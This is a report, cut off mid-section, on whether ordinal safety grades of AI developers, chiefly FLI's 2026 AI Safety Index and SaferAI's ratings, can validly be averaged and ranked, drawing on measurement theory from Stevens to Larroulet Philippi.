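# Averaging and ranking ordinal safety ratings of AI developers

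## How AI developers are graded and what kind of numbers the grades are

Several organisations grade the developers of advanced AI systems on safety. Reviewers read what a company has published about its testing, its internal rules and its plans for dangerous models, and give it letters, tiers or stepped percentages. Most of the organisations then combine these grades into a single composite score for each company and compare the companies by that score. The grades have an order, since a B is better than a C, but the grading doesn't define how much better. So it is not obvious that averaging them is valid, or what readers can learn from a ranking based on the averages.

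The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies. From highest to lowest, they were Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

Few readers of that list would dispute that Anthropic did better than Mistral, but hardly anyone would defend the claim that it is eight times as safe. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38 points) is really bigger than OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27), or whether Z.ai did better than Alibaba Cloud, which it outscored by 0.01. The answers depend on what kind of number 2.66 is.

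### Ordinal and interval scales

On an ordinal scale the values have an order, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. Places in a race are ordinal, because the gap between first and second may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal numerical differences stand for equal differences in the thing measured. On the Celsius scale, for example, a rise in temperature from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30.

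The difference matters when someone changes the numbers. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so if Rome was warmer on average than Oslo in one unit, it was also warmer in the other. In general, if every value x becomes ax + b, with a positive, then the mean m becomes am + b, and the larger mean stays larger. Ordinal grades can be rescaled in many more ways. An order-preserving rescaling is any change to the grades' numbers that keeps better grades above worse ones, and if the grades are purely ordinal, every such rescaling is as good as the original numbers.

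Suppose company P gets an A and a D in two areas, and company Q gets two Cs. If A, B, C, D and F are worth the usual 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, P averages 2.5 and Q averages 2.0. If they are worth 4, 3.5, 3, 1 and 0, better grades still get higher numbers, but P averages 2.5 and Q averages 3.0. The ranking reverses even though the grades are the same. Someone could defend the second set of values if they think the big gap in AI safety is between D and C, perhaps because a C company at least has a working safety programme. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a rule against taking means of ordinal data for this sort of reason, and statisticians have disputed the rule ever since.

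The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took its values from the US grade-point average: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. These distances aren't based on anything about AI safety. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except D- and F, which are 0.7 apart. Few school pupils get grades that low, but in the summer 2026 index, 18 of the 54 published domain grades are Fs and another 8 are D-s (counted for this report), so the widest and perhaps least considered gap on the scale has a considerable effect on the averages. FLI's web page for the same index has a coarser key, with whole letters at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and no values for plus and minus grades.

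### What the graders write down

FLI's panel for the 2026 index had seven members, mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance. The staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which are single items of judgment such as whether outside experts test a model before release. They drew on public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer reads the evidence for a whole domain and gives each company one letter grade for it, rather than grading the indicators separately. Reviewers grade against a description of absolute standards, not by comparing the companies with each other. FLI keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

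SaferAI, another nonprofit, grades something narrower, companies' safety frameworks. These are published policies on how a company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its AI models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria, SaferAI's word for indicators, and gave each company one of seven values on each: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Each value has a verbal definition, so a scorer is choosing among seven ordered descriptions rather than measuring a percentage. For example, a topic with the barest mention gets 10%, a partial treatment with sparse detail gets 25%, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%.

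Stelling and colleagues explain the uneven steps by saying that telling no mention from a minimal mention takes more precision than telling apart two cases in the middle. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns how finely a reader can distinguish between texts. It gives no reason to think that a move from 0 to 25% removes as much risk as a move from 50 to 75%, although both add the same amount to the score. Stelling and colleagues also concede that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, so an uncertain choice between the two can change a score by a quarter of the scale.

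AI Lab Watch was a website run by one person, Stein-Perlman (2025), who listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, sorted them into categories and gave each company a percentage in each category. One category was planning ahead for dangerous capabilities, in which Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are now more than a year old.

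The first doubts about that scorecard came from its maker. When launching the 2025 version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted to not feeling "great about the numbers" and called the site mostly a collection of information. A commenter asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and that more cautious alternatives would convey less. One of the site's designers added that the numbers show visitors where to look, usually where companies differ most or where scores are very low or very high. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and three months later nobody had replied. The designer's defence can be right even if that question has no answer, because scores can show visitors where to look without exact distances between them, but an average needs those distances.

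Other scorecards use yes-or-no indicators instead of graded judgments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed thirteen companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its provider of computing power. Each yes earns a point. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 indicators drawn from eight promises that AI companies had made to the US government from 2023 on. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83.3%, and Apple met 4. Wang, Huang and colleagues argue that narrow yes-or-no questions leave less room for subjectivity and let scorers concentrate on one sharp distinction, though they admit that this kind of scoring is also reductive.

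The number of indicators a company satisfies is a true count, so the statement that IBM satisfied 81 more than xAI doesn't depend on the choice of scale. But using the count to measure transparency assumes that every disclosure is worth the same. Nine of the thirteen companies name their computing provider, which Wan and colleagues describe as especially easy to do, and this earns the same point as describing the training data well enough for outsiders to rebuild it. Satisfying an indicator can also mean different things for different companies. In the White House study, fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking and tracing audio and images, but Wang and colleagues note that many of them satisfied the indicators vacuously because they develop no audio or image models.

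Another scorecard exists only as a proposal. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggested grading frameworks in six tiers, A to F, on each of seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. Each tier's definition combines how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort is proportionate to the stakes. They expected graders to have trouble telling the middle tiers apart.

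### Four steps from judgments to a ranking

Turning graders' letters or percentages into a final ranking takes up to four steps: combining scores across graders, across indicators, and across domains, and converting the result into a letter or a rank. The scorecards handle these steps differently.

| Scorecard | Graders | Indicators | Domains | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Average of the reviewers' grades | Each reviewer's discretion, no fixed weights | Plain average of six | Score, letter and rank |
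| SaferAI ratings (Stelling and colleagues) | One scorer per criterion, two more check | Weighted average, sometimes the maximum | Plain average of four | Percentage |
| AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman) | One grader | Weights for importance and for how much a criterion reveals | Weights for importance | Percentage |
| Transparency index (Wan and colleagues) | Two scorers, then discussion | Sum of 100 points | No separate step | Points out of 100 |
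| White House study (Wang and colleagues) | Two scorers, then discussion | Sum of 30 points | No separate step | Percentage |
| Framework rubric (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung) | Average, if done as a survey | Grader's judgment within each criterion | None | Seven separate grades |

**Combining graders.** Averaging over reviewers makes sense only if a C from one means roughly the same as a C from another. FLI's written standards should help with that. But not every reviewer grades every domain, so a strict reviewer lowers grades only in the domains he or she covers. If that reviewer grades all nine companies in a domain, their order there may not change much. The strictness still distorts comparisons between domains and statements about the general level of grades, such as the finding that existential safety is the industry's weakest area. Scorers in the two yes-or-no studies reached a single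 answer through discussion instead of averaging, and that answer doesn't show how far they agreed beforehand.

**Combining indicators.** In FLI's index, each reviewer combines the indicators by judgment, without a formula, so this step doesn't assume any spacing between grades. But two reviewers who both give a company a C for governance may have focused on different things, one on the whistleblowing policy and the other on the company's legal structure. FLI acknowledges a tension between giving reviewers this freedom and keeping grades consistent across the panel.

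SaferAI publishes how it averages its scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet with SaferAI's scores for an earlier edition of the index, lists Anthropic at 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for justifying which risks it leaves out. The two scores have equal weight, so they average to 30%. The seven-value scale has no description for 30%, and the number is meaningful only if the distance from 10 to 30 equals the distance from 30 to 50 in whatever the scale measures. Together, the two criteria make up 40% of the risk identification score, which makes up 25% of the total, so each counts for 5% of a company's overall score (calculated here from the published weights).

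For some criteria, SaferAI instead takes the maximum of two grades, when a company can meet the same goal in either of two ways, such as running good evaluations itself or having outsiders run them. If a given grade means the same thing for both ways, taking the maximum, unlike averaging, doesn't require knowing the distances between grades, because the larger of two grades stays larger under every order-preserving rescaling.

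Adding up scores without explicit weights still weights each topic by its number of indicators. In the White House study, the promise of public reporting has seven indicators and the promise of rewards for outsiders who find flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Wang and colleagues took the indicators from the wording of the promises, so the way officials drafted the text determined the weights.

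**Combining domains.** FLI weights its six domains equally, regardless of how many indicators each contains. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so if a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one existential safety indicator would count for 1/24 of the overall score and one information sharing indicator for 1/60. SaferAI also weights its four domains, which it calls dimensions, equally. Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49% average to 34%, the highest overall score of the twelve companies.

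In any average of this kind, a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another at a fixed rate. Anthropic's 49% for risk governance offsets its 21% for analysing and evaluating risk. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung object to this. They write that a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on the other five criteria would not be praiseworthy, since it would be a well-run policy that does not keep anyone safe. With evenly spaced values from 5 for an A to 0 for an F, that framework would average 3.6, nearer to a B than to a C (a calculation made here; the rubric has no numbers). Their objection is part of why they advise against one overall grade. They expect readers to average the seven grades anyway, with equal weights, so they suggest that someone should work out a better formula.

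Their own tentative formula multiplies the three groups of criteria together, each with a weight: (weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance). Multiplication punishes a low score in any group, as intended. However, the weights don't affect the ranking, because they combine into a single constant that is the same for every company. They would need to be exponents to have an effect. A product also depends on where zero lies, which is arbitrary even on an interval scale. For example, straight Fs in one group reduce the whole product to zero if an F counts as 0, but not if it counts as 1.

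**Turning the average into a letter or rank.** An average rarely equals the value of a letter grade, so graders need a rule for rounding it, either down or to the nearest letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but FLI prints a C+, which is consistent with rounding down. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in FLI's table of scores, which is correct if rounded down, and as a C+ in the text, which is correct if rounded to the nearest letter. Ranks discard the distances between scores. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart and Google DeepMind and Meta are 0.69 apart, yet both pairs have adjacent ranks.

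### What the numbers are for

The makers of these scorecards want to change what companies do. Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, told TIME in an interview reposted on Longterm Wiki that the aim was to make it easy to see which companies are "walking the walk". Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung hope for a race to the top, in which companies improve their frameworks because they want the public to see them as best in class. Stelling and colleagues also cite reputational pressure, as well as showing companies what their peers already do, pointing out specific gaps, and informing regulators and investors.

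These aims do not all need the same kind of number. A company can learn that its framework has no process for finding unknown risks from its grade on that one criterion and the comment beside it. Identifying the "best in class" requires an order of companies. Stelling and colleagues give tracking progress over time as a reason for having numerical scores. If that includes saying that one year's improvement was larger than another's, the scores must show the size of differences as well as their order.

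The press mostly reports the composite scores and letter grades. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the New York Times, the Financial Times, Nature and Reuters among the outlets that covered its winter 2025 edition. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), in Fortune, called that edition a report card and led with how few of the grades rose above a C. eWeek covered the summer 2026 edition under the headline *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The headline accurately reports the grades FLI published, but it depends entirely on the cut-off rule. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B-.

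According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index, published in 2023, influenced the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. For the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

If companies do respond to their scores, the distances between grades can influence which improvements they make. Under FLI's values, a company that raises one domain from F to D- gains 0.7 points there, or about 0.12 overall. Raising it from D- to D gains 0.3, or 0.05 overall (calculated here from the published scale, assuming all reviewers change their grades together). A company that cared only about its rank would do best to raise its Fs to D-s wherever it could before going further in any one domain. That incentive may be good policy, but it follows from a convention for school transcripts, and no reviewer had to judge whether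 the first step out of an F reduces risk more than twice as much as the next one.

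## The dispute over which statistics ordinal data permit

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed the rule against averaging ordinal data to resolve an argument about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science had asked a committee of physical scientists and psychologists whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed. Their test case was a loudness scale that Stevens had helped create, and one member wrote that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations.

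### Stevens's rule

Stevens thought the committee was really arguing about what "measurement" means. He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules give different kinds of scale, and the kind depends on what the person measuring can find out about the objects. Besides ordinal and interval scales, Stevens described nominal scales, where the numbers are just labels, and ratio scales such as length, on which one object can be twice as long as another.

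Each kind of scale allows some freedom in choosing the numbers. Length, for example, can be measured in feet or inches. Finally, Stevens called a statistic permissible for a scale if it keeps its meaning under every such change of numbers.

| Scale | What the measurer can establish | Changes to the numbers that lose nothing | Statistics that become permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap of labels | Number of cases, most common category |
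| Ordinal | More or less | Any order-preserving rescaling | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding any number | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Coefficient of variation |

The mean of a set of lengths is a different number in inches and in feet, but it is "intact" in Stevens's sense because an item located at the mean stays there when the units change. On an ordinal scale, an item at the mean may not stay there when the numbers change, but the item in the middle of the order stays in the middle as long as the new numbers preserve the order.

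Suppose Lab X gets a B, a B and an F in three domains, and Lab Y gets a C, a C and a D. Which lab has the higher average depends on the numbers assigned to the letters, as with companies P and Q in the earlier example.

| Values of F, D, C and B | Lab X (B, B, F) | Lab Y (C, C, D) | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 1.67 | Lab X |
| 0, 2, 3, 3.5 | 2.33 | 2.67 | Lab Y |

Lab X has the higher mean whenever twice the distance from C to B is more than the distance from F to D. The first set of values makes these quantities 2 and 1, so Lab X ranks higher, while the second makes them 1 and 2, so Lab Y does. Ranking the labs by median gives the same order under every order-preserving rescaling, because Lab X's median is a B and Lab Y's is a C.

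Following the rule still doesn't settle which lab did better, because it permits comparing lowest grades as well as medians. The worst of three letters remains the worst under any numbering that keeps their order. Lab Y does better by lowest grade, with a D against Lab X's F. People who worry about a company's weakest area will compare lowest grades, and people who want a typical grade will compare medians, but Stevens's argument doesn't help them choose. The median also ignores a good deal, since Lab X's would still be a B if its F became an A. With six domains, as in the AI Safety Index, two grades share the middle. If they are a B and a C, Stevens's argument also rules out taking the point halfway between them as the median, because he objected to that sort of interpolation on ordinal scales.

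He was less strict about averaging than the rule suggests. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them was "illegal", but that the practice had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. He thought outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, and he advised caution about conclusions.

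### Lord's football numbers

The best-known attack on the rule is a two-page story by the psychologist Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. Professor X used to teach students that test scores are ordinal and so must not be added up, but secretly added them up anyway. Now retired, the professor sells two-digit shirt numbers to the university's football players from a vending machine. The first-year team buys 1,600 of them and complains that the numbers are too low and that the second-year team is laughing at them.

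The professor consults a statistician, who averages all the numbers in the machine and gets 54.3, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16.0. The first-years' numbers average 50.3, which is 4 lower, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Multiplying that quarter by the square root of the sample size, 1,600, gives a test statistic of 10. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, implies that a random sample would produce a value that extreme less than once in 100 tries, so someone has probably tampered with the machine.

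The professor protests that football numbers aren't even ordinal, so nobody can add them. The statistician replies, "The numbers don't know that," and adds that because they "don't remember where they came from", they behave the same way regardless. Later writers often quote this as "the numbers don't know where they came from", but that wording isn't in the text. The professor then draws more than a billion random samples of 1,600, and only two of them have averages further from 54.3 than the first-years' average is.

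Lord implies that if Stevens was right, the calculation should have produced nonsense, but it produced a useful answer. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, deny that the calculation broke Stevens's rule. Shirt numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the statistician's conclusion was about the machine's bias towards low numbers. Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that this bias lies on an interval scale, for which Stevens permits means. If someone mixes the output of two machines in equal shares, the mixture's average lies halfway between the two machines' averages. From this and some related properties, they show that any other set of numbers that represents the bias in the same way must be a linear rescaling of the averages.

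The mean also happened to be suited to detecting the kind of tampering alleged. Zand Scholten and Borsboom point out that if the second-years had removed the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99, the average might not have changed, and the statistician's test would have missed the tampering.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom's reply seems to succeed against Lord's story, and Lord might not have objected much. In a 1954 follow-up letter, which they report had been cited only three times by 2009, Lord agreed that people who want an unambiguous conclusion about an ordinal property, whatever numbers represent it, should use methods that don't depend on the distances between those numbers. Zand Scholten and Borsboom concede that researchers can hardly ever be certain what kind of scale they have, and that insisting on certainty would bring psychology to "a grinding halt". They ask researchers to commit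 to a kind of scale for the property they care about, preferably with plausible arguments for it, and to check that their conclusions don't depend on more than that kind of scale supports.

The same distinction applies to the AI Safety Index. If one reviewer's grades for the nine companies averaged well below another's when converted to FLI's numbers, the two reviewers must have given different sets of grades, whatever differences in safety the letters represent. It is harder to use the averages to compare the companies' safety, because that would require some counterpart to mixing the machines, and nobody knows how to combine two companies' safety practices into a third set exactly halfway between them.

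### Whether the scale depends on the question

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that the type of scale depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows, as well as on the data. In their example, guests at a reception for statisticians received tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won a raffle. One guest compared the number with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which is a nominal use. She then looked around and said that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, treating the number as a count on a ratio scale. A man with ticket 56 realised that he had come too early to win, which required only the order of the numbers.

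They would therefore reverse Stevens's order of work, so that analysts start with their question, try any analysis that might answer it, and only then ask whether the data plausibly have the kind of scale that the conclusion requires. They also borrow an argument from the statistician John Tukey that an instrument with small calibration errors doesn't have exactly equal intervals, but treating its readings as merely ordinal would throw away much of their information.

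One of their examples uses time and speed, which are both interval scales but can lead to different results. Suppose two runners cover a 12-kilometre course at 12 and 2 kilometres an hour, and two others both run at 6. The first pair is faster on average (7 kilometres an hour against 6) but also takes longer on average (3.5 hours against 2). Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, saw no paradox here as long as researchers know whether they are interested in time or in speed. The problem arises when they treat both as measures of one underlying thing, such as fitness. Each measure is then related to fitness only by order, so the only safe conclusions are those that hold under every order-preserving rescaling. Hand also worried that anyone who searches ordinal data freely can too easily find "fascinating patterns" in the averages of subgroups.

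Velleman and Wilkinson's check is reasonable to apply to a scorecard. The AI Safety Index's composite scores depend on the distances between letters that FLI borrowed from school grades. The averages are acceptable if someone can make a case for roughly those distances. Otherwise, Velleman and Wilkinson's approach justifies the averages no more than Stevens's does.

### Representational and operational measurement

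Hand attributes the long dispute to the two sides' different ideas of what measurement is. On the representational view, objects have real relations to one another, and people choose numbers to reflect those relations. On the operational view, a quantity is whatever a specified procedure yields, and there is no underlying reality for the numbers to represent.

Hand illustrates the difference with ten rocks, ordered by which scratches which and numbered from 1 to 10. A new rock gets the number of the softest of the ten that is harder than it. A representationalist won't average these numbers, since only their order reflects anything about the rocks. An operationalist will, because other researchers can use the same ten rocks to repeat the procedure, get the same averages and make predictions from them.

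Among representationalists, Hand prefers to judge statements rather than statistics, following a definition from Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965). A statement is meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every rescaling that the scale permits. "These rocks are harder on average than those" is therefore usually meaningless for ordinal data, but it is meaningful if the averages keep the same order under every permitted rescaling. This test is clearer than asking whether the mean itself stays unchanged. Robinson (1965) blamed much of the criticism of Stevens on a lack of clarity in Stevens's position.

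With only a few categories, a researcher can check every rescaling. Hand describes a clinical trial with four possible responses (none, mild, moderate and severe), where the two extremes can be fixed at 0 and 1 while the two middle values vary between them. For Labs X and Y, this means setting F to 0 and B to 1, then trying every pair of values between them that keeps D below C. Lab X has the higher average in two thirds of the cases and Lab Y in the other third (calculated here, counting all pairs equally), so the comparison of averages fails the definition. Treating the two-thirds figure as a probability that Lab X is better would require assuming that all pairs of values are equally likely, and the letter grades provide no basis for that assumption.

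Sometimes the choice of numbers is obvious. A researcher comparing two diets for calves should average the calves' weights, not the logarithms of those weights, because, in a remark Hand relays, farmers "are not being paid by the log(kg)". AI safety, by contrast, has no agreed unit in which twice the amount is worth twice as much.

On the operational view, 2.66 is simply the number FLI's procedure produced for Anthropic, and nobody has to show that it represents an amount of safety. Reinhard Niederée, a measurement theorist whom Hand quotes, thought this approach suited officials who need a plausible decision rule but usually begged the question in science. Hand partly agreed, but replied that many other people also need shared conventions and that operational measures are useful if they predict things. A safety index would be useful in this way if its scores predicted, for example, which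 companies later had serious incidents.

The operational view also has a problem that its defenders can't easily avoid. If the procedure defines the quantity, the procedure has to be exact, and changing it creates a new quantity. FLI leaves each reviewer to decide how to combine the evidence within a domain, so a large part of the procedure is unspecified. Its web page also gives the letter grades different values from its full key, and an operationalist would consider these two different measures with the same name.

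Hand describes a third view, the classical one, on which some attributes really are quantities and a score is a better or worse indicator of them. For example, researchers can measure hunger by how many grams of food an animal eats. Grams are a ratio scale for food, but their logarithm would measure hunger just as well, so they are at best an ordinal measure of hunger. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a count of disclosures as an indicator of transparency, so the count is likewise at best an ordinal measure of transparency.

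### Why statistical tests are a separate matter

Textbooks often turn Stevens's rule into advice to use tests on means for interval data and tests on ranks for ordinal data. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, shows the appeal of this advice with four invented people. One pet owner is very satisfied with life and another is moderately satisfied, while one person without pets is moderately dissatisfied and another is very dissatisfied. When their answers are coded as 4, 3, 2 and 1, a t-test, which compares means, finds no statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.106). When they are coded as 1002, 1000, 1 and 0, which keeps the same order, the difference is highly significant (p < 0.001). The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only ranks, gives p = 0.33 both times.

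Williams still rejects the advice as a strict rule. The assumptions behind a t-test concern the distribution of the data or errors, not the type of scale. Researchers may also have no interest in whether their results would hold under another coding, especially one that assigns 1 and 1000 to adjacent categories. Stevens's definition was so loose that people could claim an interval scale of film quality just by asking viewers whether *Saw IV* and *Maid in Manhattan* differ more in quality than *Maid in Manhattan* and *The Godfather*.

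The assumptions of the t-test hardly matter for the AI Safety Index, because it compares nine particular companies, not a sample from a larger population. The question of what the distances between letters mean remains, and two of Williams's other points bear on it. First, adding up several ordinal items may give a smoother spread of totals, but it doesn't turn them into an interval scale, so averaging six domains can't fix a problem with the letters. Second, a scale with a lowest category hides differences among the cases in that category. The index has many Fs, and an F may cover both a company that just missed a D- and one that did nothing. The averages may therefore understate how far the weakest companies are behind.

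### From scores to what they stand for

Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, calls the two camps libertarians and bureaucrats and defends a position between them. In his main example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2 and women 2.1, a significant difference on a t-test. He argues that libertarians can conclude that the two groups gave different patterns of answers, because the averages could not differ otherwise. This is a statistical hypothesis about the answers to one survey. But he agrees with the bureaucrats that further assumptions are needed to support a research hypothesis about something beyond the survey, such as employees' attitudes or who is likely to leave the company.

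Scores can differ clearly between groups without showing how the groups differ in the trait being measured. Mayo-Wilson takes an example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus, who criticised experiments on forgetting in 1978. Suppose one group's rate of correct recall falls from 80% to 40% over some period and another's falls from 90% to 70% (invented figures). The first group seems to forget faster. But near the top of the scale, people might have to lose a lot of memory before their recall drops even slightly, in which case the second group could have lost more. Loftus showed that the inference from recall to memory is valid if recall rises linearly with memory strength.

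Mayo-Wilson generalises this. A claim that mentions no units, such as "Ada is twice as tall as Boris", is meaningful only if every proper scale gives the same answer. "Ada is three taller than Boris" is not meaningful, because it could be true in inches and false in feet. A researcher can validly infer a claim without units from the matching claim about scores if the claim without units is meaningful and the scores are a proper scale for the attribute. For example, to conclude from FLI's scores that company A's lead in safety over company B is larger than B's lead over company C, it would be enough that safety has an interval scale and that the scores rise linearly with it.

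Mayo-Wilson stresses that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Finishing places in a race are not a proper scale of time, but if every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the first team must have the faster average time. Some comparisons of averages of ordinal data are safe in the same way. Many good scientific arguments also fall short of mathematical proof, so failing the conditions doesn't make a conclusion worthless, but the conclusion then needs other evidence, such as a record of successful prediction.

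### Scales between ordinal and interval

Most participants in this dispute assume that a scale is merely ordinal if its steps are not known to be equal. Larroulet Philippi (2022), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that many real scales are probably between ordinal and interval. For example, someone might know that a scale's steps are unequal but that no step is three or more times as large as any other. That person can't treat the scale as interval, but can rule out many order-preserving rescalings.

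Partial knowledge of the distances between grades can be enough to settle which lab has the higher average. Lab X does unless the step from F to D is at least twice the step from C to B. So anyone who is sure that every step is less than twice as large as any other can conclude that Lab X has the higher average, without knowing any of the distances (worked out here). Lab X also has the higher average if the steps never get smaller as the grades rise. If the steps never get larger, either lab could have the higher average, since both sets of values in the example fit that description.

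Larroulet Philippi's main argument represents a researcher's beliefs as probabilities. If the steps between ratings are all equal, a higher computed average proves that the group really is higher on average. The more uneven the steps may be, the weaker this evidence becomes, and if they are wildly uneven, the averages might provide no evidence at all. A flat ban on comparing ordinal averages would be justified only if the researcher were nearly certain that the steps are wildly uneven, which is a strong belief and very different from knowing only the order. A researcher who thought every degree of unevenness equally likely would still get some evidence from the averages.

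Larroulet Philippi admits that that researcher's even spread of belief is itself an assumption, so the argument is weaker against someone who claims complete ignorance. Such a person could refuse to assign any probabilities and say that any degree of unevenness is possible. Larroulet Philippi replies that this position is also extreme, because researchers usually know something about their scales.

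The standard textbook example of an ordinal scale supports that reply. Friedrich Mohs ranked minerals from 1 to 10 by which could scratch which. He believed the steps were fairly similar in size, except for the last one, and according to Larroulet Philippi, work by David Tabor in 1954 largely confirmed this. Larroulet Philippi concludes in a companion paper, *Against Prohibition*, that even a qualified ban on comparing ordinal averages is unjustified, because such comparisons require weaker assumptions than a fully quantitative scale does.

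This position looks like the most useful one for anyone reading a safety scorecard, but it requires readers to judge the spacing of the grades themselves. Mohs had handled the minerals and Tabor could test them, whereas the scorecards contain no comparable evidence about how far a D is from a C. Readers who think the steps are fairly even have to rely on their own sense of what the grades describe. Even FLI's values don't meet the simple condition that settled the case of Labs X and Y, because the step from F to D- is more than twice the step from D- to D.

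### Three claims about the 2026 index

In the summer 2026 index, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. None of the writers above discusses AI companies, but their arguments affect what people can say about these averages.

| Position | "The panel's average grade was 2.66" | "Anthropic ranks above OpenAI" | "The gap between first and second is larger than that between second and third" |
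|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens, strict rule | Mean not permissible | Not permissible if it relies on means | Not permissible |
| Lord | Correct arithmetic | True of the numbers | True of the numbers |
| Zand Scholten and Borsboom | Describes the grades only | Needs an argument for an interval scale, or a method based on order | Needs an argument for an interval scale |
| Velleman and Wilkinson | Fine as a summary | Fine if the distances it needs are plausible | Fine if the distances it needs are plausible |
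| Hand, representational view | Needs the values of the letters | Meaningful if every order-preserving rescaling agrees | Generally meaningless for ordinal grades |
| Hand, operational view | True, given FLI's procedure | True, given FLI's procedure | True, given FLI's procedure |
| Williams | Fine for one coding | Fine for one coding | Fine for one coding |
| Mayo-Wilson | True of the scores | Needs a link from scores to safety | Needs a link that preserves differences |
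| Larroulet Philippi | True of the scores | Some evidence, depending on how uneven the steps may be | Needs stronger beliefs about the steps |

The average is the least troublesome of the three as long as it is given with the number assigned to each letter grade. Even averages on an interval scale need this kind of information, since an average temperature of 15 is useless without "Celsius". With FLI's key, 2.66 correctly summarizes the grades. The dispute is over treating that number as an amount of safety.

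The claim about gaps requires the strongest assumptions about the scale. The first gap is 0.38 and the second is 0.27, but moving Anthropic from 2.66 to 2.50 would shrink the first gap to 0.22 without changing the order of the three companies. Taking square roots or logarithms of the three averages is a gentler change and leaves the first gap larger (calculated here from the published scores). A reader who thinks the scale's intervals are only slightly uneven might therefore accept the claim. But these changes apply only to the final averages, and changing the values of the letters before averaging could move each company by a different amount.

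Ranks are ordinal, but FLI's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI can still depend on the distances between letters, as the order of Labs X and Y does, because FLI ranks companies by their averages. The two averages, 2.66 and 2.28, aren't enough to determine whether it does. One has to check, using the letters that the two companies received in each domain, whether any order-preserving rescaling would put OpenAI ahead.

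## Rankings that need no distances between grades

The right comparison of two companies' grades is enough to show whether some rescaling would reverse their order, so there is no need to try each rescaling. The example here uses three invented companies, Oak, Elm and Ash, with grades in five domains.

| Domain | Oak | Elm | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C | D |
| Current harms | B | C | D |
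| Safety frameworks | D | F | B |
| Existential safety | F | A | B |
| Governance | F | B | C |

If the letters are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, Elm averages 2.2, Ash 2.0 and Oak 1.4 (calculated here, like all the later figures for these companies).

### Dominance in every domain

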